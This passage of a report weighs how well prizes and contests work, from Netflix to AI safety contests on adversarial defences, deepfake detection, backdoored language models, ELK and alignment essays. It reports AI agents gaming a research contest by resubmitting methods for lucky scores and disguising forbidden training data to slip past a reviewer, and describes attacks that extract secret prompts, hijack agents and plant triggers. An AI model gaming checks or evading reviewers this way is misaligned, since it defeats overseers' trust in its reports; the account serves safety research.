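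They separated problems that needed one kind of knowledge, such as simple mathematics, from those that combined several. Problems of the first kind typically had a standard solution, and in one example 82% of the submissions were correct. In a harder problem that combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, only 47 of the 338 people who opened it wrote a program that passed the tests.

| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in best score per extra rival |
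|---|---|---|
| One kind of knowledge | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Several kinds of knowledge | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

These changes are small compared with the average best score of 314 points. But the contrast between the two types of problem was statistically significant, and it led the researchers to recommend free entry only when nobody knows which approach will work. Their evidence can't establish what happens when a contest grows from 20 entrants to 5,000, or lasts for years instead of 75 minutes.

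More rivals may also affect strong and weak entrants differently. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) examined 755 contests and found that most people did worse against more rivals, while the most skilled did better. That would suit a sponsor who needs only one good entry. In the 2011 analysis, though, an extra rival lowered the higher scores more than the lower ones, so the effect on the best entrants remains uncertain.

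Lakhani took part in all four of these studies of InnoCentive and TopCoder and later joined InnoCentive's scientific advisory board. Two of the 2013 paper's authors worked for TopCoder. The scores and running times are objective enough, but none of the four studies establishes whether a hired team could have done as well for the same money.

### Do winners merely learn the test?

A winning program could also do well on the contest's test but badly elsewhere, because entrants can tune their programs to the scores they receive.

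The Netflix teams hardly overfitted to the quiz ratings. The RMSE of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos was only 0.0013 higher on the test ratings than on the quiz ratings, and The Ensemble's was 0.0014 higher. Cinematch, which nobody had tuned to the quiz, had a gap of 0.0012, so nearly all of the increase came from the test ratings being slightly harder to predict. The teams were so close that the small remainder still turned The Ensemble's lead on the quiz ratings into a tie on the test ratings.

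Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, also ranks winners on a private portion of the test data, and the evidence from its contests is mostly reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites research by Roelofs and colleagues finding that public rankings predicted the private ones very well, even with thousands of teams. In a photo-rating contest that Blum and Hardt analysed in *The Ladder* (2015), the 50 best entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data.

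One exception was a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which the team in first place on the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private data. The team had openly adjusted its settings to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The eventual winner's lead was solid. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also identifies contests with large differences between public and private scores, and warns against relying on a fixed public test.

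Small tests are at greater risk of overfitting. The ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles (unconnected with the Alignment Research Center), used the same 100 private tasks for years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the danger of overfitting. Many safety tests have hundreds of questions at most, so they are closer in size to the ARC Prize's test than to Netflix's, which had 2.8 million ratings.

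Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a new entry clearly beats its previous best. This leaks less information, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) identified a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. The paper also points out that some entrants might overfit the public leaderboard on purpose, to discourage rivals from making a final submission. A separate secret test for the final ranking, like Netflix's, protects against both problems.

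### When is a prize likely to work?

Successful contests start with a goal that the sponsor can state and check. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard this as essential, and every contest described above had either a score or written criteria. But a clear goal can still be the wrong one. Netflix wanted better recommendations and, as Amatriain acknowledges, chose RMSE as a substitute because it was easier to measure. The hidden test could show whether a program predicted ratings well, but not whether predicting ratings was the best way to help customers. A prize for a misuse classifier runs the same risk if it tests entries on a fixed list of harmful requests, because real attackers will change their wording once the classifier is in use.

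Netflix could also have set an impossible target without knowing it, because people don't rate films consistently and no program can predict their ratings perfectly. Amatriain thinks the 10% target was fairly close to the limit of what was possible, which might explain why the final improvements were so hard to find.

A prize makes most sense when the sponsor cannot tell who will succeed. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, was sure the answer would come from astronomy. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a better clock. If Parliament had given grants on Newton's advice, it would have paid astronomers. If a sponsor already knows which team can do the work, and the approach is routine, hiring that team is simpler and avoids the loss of effort that Boudreau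 and colleagues measured.

Entrants also need to be able to attempt the problem with little equipment or preparation. Netflix chose a dataset that would just fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. In a contest to speed up genetics software, the organisers extracted the relevant function from a program of about 98,000 lines, so that entrants could start without studying the rest. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* reports that they also stated the task in general mathematical terms. On InnoCentive, people were less likely to submit a solution if the company required a physical demonstration instead of a written proposal. They were also less likely to enter for larger prizes, probably because these signalled harder problems. A safety method that entrants can test only by training a very large model would therefore be a poor subject for an open prize, unless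 the sponsor supplied the computing power.

### Duplicated effort and unpaid work

Much of the work that goes into contests earns nothing. If the working hours in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey hold for all the submissions they counted, entrants spent around 61,000 hours on the 166 problems, about 86% of them on submissions that won no money. This estimate is rough because it relies on averages from a partial sample, in which winners reported 112 hours each and losers 33.

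Only some of that work was duplication. When a problem is uncertain, the sponsor needs people to try different approaches, even though most will fail. Effort is wasted when many people try the same thing. Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a Caltech professor who used the Netflix data in a course, graded each team on how much its program improved the whole class's blend, so a team that copied the most popular method would gain little. The Grand Prize Team divided its potential winnings on the same principle. A sponsor could also divide a prize this way where entries can be combined, as different misuse classifiers perhaps could.

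Publishing intermediate results also reduces duplication, because later entrants can build on them, as Sill did with BellKor's results. If a safety method is sensitive, however, publishing these results tells more people how it works.

Unpaid work also limits who can take part. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports that Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, boasted of getting "Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". The TopCoder biology contest paid little more, at about $2.20 per hour worked. Sill could spend most of a year on the Netflix Prize after leaving a hedge fund job, and later got paid consulting work from it, but few people can afford to take that chance. Open entry did not bring equal participation on InnoCentive either, where women made up 15.6% of those who read a problem in full and 11.4% of those who submitted a solution.

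Grants also exclude people, usually those without credentials or contacts. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, by an organiser of medical-data contests, cites several studies suggesting that well-designed competitions can widen access for researchers outside the main centres. Chabbert and Piotte, for example, would have had trouble winning a research grant in a field where they had no record. But they could compete only because their jobs left them enough spare time. A sponsor can help people with less time or money by paying stipends to promising teams partway through a contest, choosing them by their scores so far rather than their credentials.

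## What have AI safety contests with a measurable target produced?

Contests that score entries automatically have drawn capable people to AI safety problems. The best entries usually beat the baseline methods the organisers supplied, but fewer of the winning methods have lasted. A defence that won in 2017 failed completely once attackers studied it, and Facebook chose not to run the detector that won its $500,000 first prize. The AI Cyber Challenge, organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, probably produced the most practical tools, but hardly anyone outside the teams could use them afterwards.

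### A defence that won and then failed

An adversarial example is a photograph changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, in a way that makes an image classifier mislabel it. In 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest on adversarial examples at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call resistance to adversarial examples an important part of AI safety, because similar weaknesses might let someone take control of a very powerful AI system.

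Some teams submitted attacks, which were programs that altered images, and others submitted defences, which were classifiers meant to label the altered images correctly. The final round had 156 attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran every defence against the output of every attack, using 5,000 photographs they had kept secret. An attack could change each colour value in an image by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attackers did not know which classifiers they would face and could not test images on them.

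A defence's score was the share of altered images it labelled correctly, averaged over all attacks. After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's score against the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL, from Tsinghua University | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
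| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

An attacker will keep using an attack that works, so the last column is closer to what a user of the defence would experience. If the organisers had ranked entries by that column, Moraes would have won and TSAIL would have finished behind at least four other teams.

TSAIL trained a neural network to clean each image before it reached the classifier. The team trained the network to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the unaltered original, which worked better than trying to restore the original pixels. The contest entry combined four classifiers, each with its own cleaning network, according to the team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

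The team published its code and trained weights. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used them to attack the method with an unmodified standard technique, applied to the cleaning network and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% without any colour value changing by more than 4. They tested the published implementation, not the four-part contest entry, but averaging four systems with the same weakness would probably not have helped much.

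Publishing the code gave attackers what they needed, but it also let outsiders discover that the method did not work against an informed attacker. Without publication, a developer considering the method would have had little evidence to judge it by except the 95.3% figure.

### Why defences need a different test from film recommenders

Netflix could use a fixed test because its customers had already rated the films and would not change their ratings to defeat a recommender. People attacking a safety method, however, change what they send once they learn what it blocks. Keeping the test secret does not solve this, because whoever wrote its attacks had not yet seen the defence.

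A sponsor wants to know how well a defence holds up against the best attack an informed person could find with a given amount of time and computing power. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because nobody can list all the possible attacks. A contest can only estimate it by getting people to look for good ones. The score then depends partly on the attackers' skill and effort, so a defence may score well because nobody competent attacked it.

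Fixed tests can greatly overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The NIPS contest was a partly realistic test because independent teams wrote the attacks and had a reason to make them strong, but both sides submitted their final programs at the same time. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, made the defenders go first. Each defending team had to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions. Other teams then tried to extract the secrets by chatting with the models. Attackers broke every defence at least once, and the organisers published more than 137,000 of the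 conversations.

Rejecting a defence after a single break is a harsh standard, however. A defence that fails after a week of expert effort is more useful than one that fails on the first try, so a sponsor could score defences by how much work it takes to break them. The sponsor also needs to test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is secure but useless.

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, which finished in 2025, dealt with both problems by paying attackers as well as defenders and by counting usefulness in the score. Five university teams trained AI coding assistants to write secure code and refuse malicious requests, while five others built automated systems to make the assistants fail. The teams competed in several tournaments, so each side could respond to what the other had done. Every team received $250,000 to take part. The best defender, the University of Illinois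 Urbana-Champaign, and the best attacker, Purdue University, each won another $250,000. Amazon had picked the ten teams from written proposals, so the challenge was partly a grant programme and would have excluded most of the people who entered the Netflix Prize.

Open entry makes adaptive testing harder. At NIPS, the organisers used 100 rented machines to run every attack against every defence on every photograph, which took up to 83 million classifications, but skilled people cannot study 107 defences one by one. A sponsor expecting many entries could use a fixed test to eliminate the weak ones, then pay attackers to concentrate on a few finalists. Those attackers would need to know how the finalists' methods work, so the sponsor would have to reveal the best entries to some outsiders even if it published nothing.

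Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggests a prize for using a weak AI model to build a supervisor for a stronger, deliberately misaligned one. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the stronger model's malicious actions within a compute limit. If those actions came from a fixed list, the prize could go to a supervisor that had only learned to recognise that list.

### Facebook's deepfake contest

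In September 2019, Facebook announced a contest to detect deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. The contest offered $1 million in prizes, and its partners included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. By the March 2020 deadline, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

Earlier collections of training videos often used people who had not agreed to appear, so Facebook hired 3,426 actors who consented to having their faces altered. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting training set of about 119,000 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fakes.

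A public leaderboard ranked entries on another 4,000 clips. For the final ranking, Facebook ran the entrants' programs on 10,000 videos that the entrants never received. Half of these videos came from the internet.

Accuracy improved during the contest. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters that the first serious entries were about 59% accurate, according to VentureBeat, and the best accuracy on the public test eventually reached 82.56%. But on the hidden videos, the winning entry, by an engineer named Selim Seferbekov, was only 65.18% accurate. Seferbekov had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the team that came second had been 37th.

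These falls were far larger than the tiny gap between the two Netflix scores. Some entrants may have tuned their models to the public leaderboard, but Facebook had also made the hidden test different on purpose, and the scores used for the ranking suggest that this mattered more. Each program gave a probability that a video was fake, and Facebook calculated its log loss:

log loss = average of −ln(probability that the program gave to the correct answer)

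A program that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to its total log loss for that video, and one that gives it 10% adds 2.30. Answering 50% every time produces an average log loss of 0.69, and about 40% of the final submissions did worse than that. Seferbekov's program achieved a very good score of 0.20 on new clips made with Facebook's actors, but scored 0.66 on the internet videos. A program with a poor score may still have learned something useful, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Given one fake and one genuine video from the internet, the best model would rate the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time.

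That is still too weak for checking a whole social network. When Dolhansky and colleagues set Seferbekov's program to catch 90% of the fakes among the internet videos, only 54% of the videos it flagged were fake. At a stricter setting, which caught 10% of the fakes, 98% of the flagged videos were fake. But the researchers point out that fakes may make up less than one in a million videos on a real platform. At that rate, even the strict setting would produce around 20,000 false alarms for every fake it caught, assuming half of the test's internet videos were fake.

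The first two teams' log losses differed by only 0.0005, and *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that removing a few fakes or blurring the videos slightly more could have changed the order of the top five. When results are this close, a sponsor might do better to split the money evenly among the top teams.

### The disqualified team

All Faces Are Real, the team that led the preliminary standings, did not get the prize. The rules let entrants train on outside data if it was free to everyone and they announced it on the contest forum. The team had used a public collection of faces from Flickr and images from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. Facebook decided that some of this data appeared to infringe other people's rights. Under a separate rule about winners' documentation, it also asked the team to provide permission from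 the people shown, but the team had no way to identify them.

Facebook's concern was reasonable, since it had worked hard to get consent for its own videos and was about to publish the winning method. But it enforced the requirement only after the work was finished. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), many entrants had complained that the rules on outside data were ambiguous, and Seferbekov's question about YouTube videos had gone unanswered for three months. A sponsor could avoid this by having teams declare their data and ruling on it well before the deadline.

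### What Facebook published and what it kept private

The prize rules required Seferbekov to make the winning algorithm public. Before the release, Facebook had researchers at three universities try to trick the winning models to find their weaknesses. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020) confirms that the winners then published their designs and training methods.

Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* that Schroepfer expected Facebook's engineers to borrow ideas from the winning program. He said they would not use the program itself, partly because people could work out how to fool it. Facebook already had a detector in use, which it kept secret to prevent reverse-engineering, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*.

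Netflix didn't use its winning entry because of the engineering effort required, whereas Facebook's publication rule made the winning program less suitable for Facebook to use. The prize may have been sensible spending if Facebook mainly wanted more researchers to work on detection, which Schroepfer thought they had neglected, but it would have been a poor way to get a detector to install.

The published models were more useful to Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias, data scientists at IQT Labs, who planned to build leading entries into a detection tool called FakeFinder. IQT Labs had also entered the contest.

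Detectors of this kind have done much worse on newer fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on suspected fakes that social media users and journalists had flagged during 2024. It used a measure called AUC, which is 1 for a detector that always rates fakes as more suspicious than genuine material and 0.5 for one that guesses. The video detectors' AUC was 50% lower than in earlier tests. Seferbekov's program was not among those tested, but it had already performed poorly on internet videos in 2020. Training the detectors on some of the new material improved their results, but they still did not match human forensic analysts. For a method like this, a sponsor might get more from a smaller annual prize, with new fakes each time, than from one large prize.

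*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that used submitted code to check its results. The organisers released the test videos only 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission from each team. Someone could still have labelled the videos by hand, so the organisers then ran the leading teams' programs on a second set that no entrant had seen, and the rankings hardly changed.

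### Looking for hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that someone planted in an AI model. The model acts normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger. A developer who uses someone else's model would like to know whether it contains a trojan.

The first Trojan Detection Challenge, in 2022, offered $50,000 for finding trojans that the organisers had designed to be hard to detect. The organisers' summary, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), reports that entrants did much better than strong existing methods. To be paid, winners had to share their method, code and models, according to the contest's *Prizes* page. This was more than Netflix required, since Netflix never asked for trained weights.

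The 2023 edition moved to language models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists a $30,000 reward, with 188 participants in the smaller-model trojan track and 121 in the larger-model track. The organisers gave entrants the harmful phrases the trojans produced and asked them to work out the triggers. One score measured how often an entrant's input made the model produce the right phrase. A second, called recall, measured how closely the inputs matched the triggers the organisers had planted.

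Entrants scored well on producing the phrases but poorly on finding the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by one of the entrants, reports a best score of 0.987 on producing the phrases, against 0.056 for the organisers' best method. Many other teams also scored close to 1. But that run's recall of the planted triggers was only 0.167, and submitting random sentences similar to the triggers would have scored about 0.14. Entrants had become very good at making a model produce a given phrase, so the first score alone would have made the problem look nearly solved, even though they had learned almost nothing about which trigger someone had planted.

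Even the first task was easier than a developer's, because a developer does not start with a list of the harmful phrases. Another account of the contest, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), questions whether finding the planted triggers is feasible. It notes that researchers have built toy models whose trojans are provably impossible to find under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that the technique might extend to modern language models. A sponsor can therefore set a precise, reliably scored target that no entrant can reach.

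Removing a trojan may be easier than identifying its trigger. In a separate contest on removal, six of the 44 teams beat the best published results, according to the IEEE Computer Society.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 in a similar contest with far larger models. Jane Street had used a reported 20,000 hours of processor time to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, it gave entrants the full weights, online access to the models and a smaller model to practise on. The weights were too large for an ordinary computer, so the online access opened the contest to people without a data centre.

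About 15 people found the practice trigger, three fully worked out the first of the main models, and nobody fully worked out the other two, according to Jane Street's results as reported by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. One entrant, Kruger (2026), had listed all three models as solved in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. A large model does many odd things when people probe it, and an entrant can easily mistake one of them for the planted behaviour. Jane Street could tell whether a claimed solution was right because it knew the answers.

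The official answers were not perfectly accurate, though. The practice model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often reacted to any mention of pi. An entrant who reported the broader trigger would have described the model more accurately than the official answer did. Contests with planted faults need judges, or at least rules, for cases like this.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and its unusable winners

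DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, had teams build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for systems that do this work on their own. Although the contest concerns the safety of ordinary software more than that of AI models, it provides the best evidence of what happens when a sponsor makes entrants publish everything.

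Teams could not touch their systems after the final round began. Each system received one software project after another and had to find and fix the flaws within a fixed budget for computing and AI models, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). The task suited automatic scoring because running the software can show whether a flaw is real and whether a repair works. The organisers had also planted flaws, so they had a known set to check the results against. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and they discovered 18 others that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, led by Taesoo Kim of the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize.

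DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered support for turning them into products, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its winning system. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that, months later, all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that built them because they depended on the contest's cloud computing set-up, which no longer existed.

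Chin and colleagues then wrote a framework that lets such systems run on ordinary machines and moved Team Atlanta's system into it. The system found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight widely tested open-source projects. So the winning method worked outside the contest. But Kim is one of the researchers who moved it, and a group that had not built the system might have found the job much harder. The Netflix engineers also had to rework the code they received. A sponsor who wants others to adopt a method could hold back part of the prize until someone outside the team has successfully installed and run the program.

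### What AI agents leave for human entrants

The experiments by Chen and colleagues were in effect a contest between AI agents, with a leaderboard, hidden test questions and a ban on copying from stronger models. For each kind of bad behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a shared survey of earlier research and could read one another's results and code.

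For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method raised the scores that the agents could see and also improved the model on a benchmark they did not know about. The improvement remained when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. These results are encouraging, given that the winning deepfake detectors lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar videos, but none of the tests involved people determined to defeat the new training.

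The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Each of the 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours. They had only one attempt, and for three of the seven behaviours they tackled, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability. Because the researchers could not revise their ideas, Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison with the agents.

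The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. At $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus roughly 75 hours on one processor to train the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea. Entrants in an open contest could revise their entries, and most would probably use agents themselves. The contest would then mainly reward whoever ran the agents best or could afford the most of them, and the sponsor could often run agents itself for less money.

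The study found no sign that people helped by pointing the agents in a good direction. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. The human ideas were not clearly more original either. The agents tended to follow the existing literature, and for one behaviour 98% of their methods were variations on a single approach. But when the researchers made agents discard unoriginal proposals, an AI judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ones. In wider testing, one of these two methods held up much better than the standard approach and the other did worse.

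A sponsor that lets agents enter will also have to watch for cheating. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. Only the resubmissions that got lucky gained anything. These agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection, but a cash prize would attract people with a reason to make their agents try harder.

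The approach may extend to the companies' own models. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's score on behavioural tests to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%. Sonnet was optimising for those same tests, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well it did.

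People seem to have more to contribute before the scoring starts, by deciding what to measure. When the agents optimised for one benchmark, their methods did not work on others, so they needed several different benchmarks, which the researchers had to choose and check. Some dangerous behaviour has no benchmark because it is too new or too rare. A prize for good tests might therefore be a better use of human effort than another prize for high scores on existing ones. Automatic scoring could check some things about a new test, such as whether it separates models already known to differ, but a person would still have to judge whether it measures the right thing.

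Other safety research has no reliable score and may never have one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment depends on many tasks that lack such a score, and that AI agents working on them could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then believe that an unsafe system was safe.

Where a good score exists, a sponsor could run agents on the problem first and offer the prize only for beating their result. This would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars for a problem of the size Chen and colleagues studied, and the sponsor would avoid paying for something it could have produced itself. Entrants would also have a realistic idea of what they had to beat before spending months on unpaid work.

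## What have AI safety prizes decided by judges produced?

Sponsors use expert judges when nobody has a reliable way to score entries, which is true of much alignment research. These prizes have produced some useful tests for AI systems and clearer statements of open problems, and have brought a few new researchers into the field. None seems to have produced a finished technique for making an AI system safer. Experts also disagree a good deal about which entries are best, and AI models have made weak entries very easy to write.

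### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano invited anyone to post technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment in public and enter them for a prize. They planned to pay out $5,000 but tripled the sum when more than 40 entries arrived. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, called the prize a success and opened a second round. There were four rounds in all:

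| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Winners | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | From 12 people | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that the third round's deadline had been too short, so they allowed more than five months for the fourth, but received only ten entries. They ended the prize in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* because participation had kept falling. They had doubled the guaranteed prize money from $5,000 to $10,000 after the first round, so participation probably didn't fall for lack of money.

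The field may have been too small. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who both worked at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each won money in three of the four rounds. People with an alignment idea ready to write up probably entered early, and a few months was too short for many newcomers to learn the subject.

Garrabrant won $5,000 in the first round for "Goodhart Taxonomy", which classifies the ways that pursuing a measure can fail to deliver what it stands for. In a comment on the announcement, Garrabrant wrote that the piece had sat 20% finished in a drafts folder for months and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. The comment is unusually direct evidence that a prize caused a piece of work, although a winner may be inclined to credit the prize. A colleague later worked with Garrabrant to turn part of the piece into a formal paper.

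Alexander Turner came closest to producing a method. Turner won $2,500 in the third round for posts on how to stop an AI system causing unwanted side effects, and $7,500 in the fourth for a new approach, which penalises the system for actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. Turner later tested the approach in simple simulated worlds.

### A prize for getting an AI to report what it knows

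In early 2022, ARC, the non-profit behind the white-box estimation contest, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* summarises the standard example, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Engineers want to train a "reporter", a program that reads the system's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can reward only answers that people can check. This training would reward an honest reporter, but it would also reward one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give different answers only when someone has tampered with the cameras, which is when the owner most needs the truth. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that asking the reporter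 whether it is honest doesn't help, because a reporter that tells people what they expect to hear would also say yes.

Entrants acted as builders, proposing ways to train the reporter, and ARC acted as breaker, trying to describe a situation in which each proposal would still produce a dishonest reporter. ARC had already published a list of such counterexamples. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry that survived the whole list won at least $5,000, even if ARC could break it with a new counterexample. The $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and thought promising enough, or one that ARC needed a new idea to break.

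One popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system do another task. Entrants hoped that a true account of the vault would be more useful than a false one. ARC's first objection was that a dishonest reporter could pass useful information to the second system in code, through its choice of words. Some entrants dealt with this by allowing only short answers and checking that they were consistent. ARC then pointed out that the reporter could still hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as those about events on the far side of the moon. This objection needed an extra assumption about what the reporter could do, so ARC awarded these proposals prizes even though it thought they could fail.

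The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, costing $274,000 in total. The largest prize was $20,000, so nobody earned the $50,000. ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples among the entries, but it had already considered most of the approaches. It had not expected so many entrants to converge on the same ones. About half of the winning proposals it listed were versions of the idea about helping a second AI system.

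ARC admitted that its judging involved many fuzzy calls and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it had no time to correct its mistakes. The judges had written the problem, so a panel that knew less about the subject would probably have struggled more. But the rules required ARC's judges to find a specific flaw, which other people could then examine. That is more useful to a losing entrant than a numerical score, and it gave later researchers a list of ideas and the objections to them.

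The Alignment Research Center later described a different open problem as central to its work on ELK. The problem is how to formalise the "presumption of independence", which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The center's 2026 white-box contest grew out of that research and is scored automatically.

### Prizes for test cases

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, was for finding tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Its organisers could measure this trend automatically, but judges decided whether a task was important enough to win. The organisers offered a first prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. The judges decided that none of the more than 80 entries deserved a first or second prize, and gave third prizes to 11.

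One winning task described a bet and asked whether taking it had been a good decision. Larger models tended to call a bad bet good if it paid off. Researchers at Google led by Jason Wei then tried the 11 winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much computation. On six of the tasks, performance fell as models grew but recovered in the largest ones, and on only four did it still decline steadily. OpenAI's GPT-4 later answered every question in the betting task correctly.

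In hindsight, the judges' decision not to award the $100,000 looks sensible. The winning tasks were still useful, because researchers needed them to discover that the trends could reverse. A sponsor who pays for evidence of a lasting problem could withhold part of the award until someone has repeated the test on the next generation of models.

SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, asked for new tests of AI risks. In 2025 it awarded $250,000 in total, as three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Two of the winners were Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and AgentDojo, which measures whether instructions planted in material such as emails can take control of an AI agent. US government testers had used both before the winners were announced. This suggests that SafeBench picked tests people wanted, but the prizes may have played little part in getting them made.

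Tests are easier to judge than ideas about alignment, because a judge can run a test on several models and see whether the results are sensible and varied. Prizes for tests also make sense because, as discussed earlier, AI agents can now optimise for existing tests, so human effort is useful for writing new ones.

### The people these contests found

Several sponsors hoped to find researchers as well as ideas. AI Alignment Awards, which offered $100,000 across two contests, expected that people who could reason well about its two problems would suit alignment research. One problem was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. The other was corrigibility, getting a system to let people correct it or shut it down, even if that stops it achieving its goal. Entrants could win by improving an existing approach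 or identifying a new difficulty.

AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus five honourable mentions of $1,000. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an account of how goal misgeneralisation happens, which argued that a system tends to learn something that normally precedes and leads to the intended goal, instead of the goal itself. In the first stage, students screened 500-word summaries. Some critics thought this made the competition look like an essay contest and would put off established researchers.

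Ruthenis had also won an ELK prize. John Maxwell won money in the first AI Alignment Prize and again from ARC. Abram Demski also won money in both competitions, including a shared first prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. These repeat wins suggest that the sponsors were drawing on a small community. The ELK winners also included established researchers such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind.

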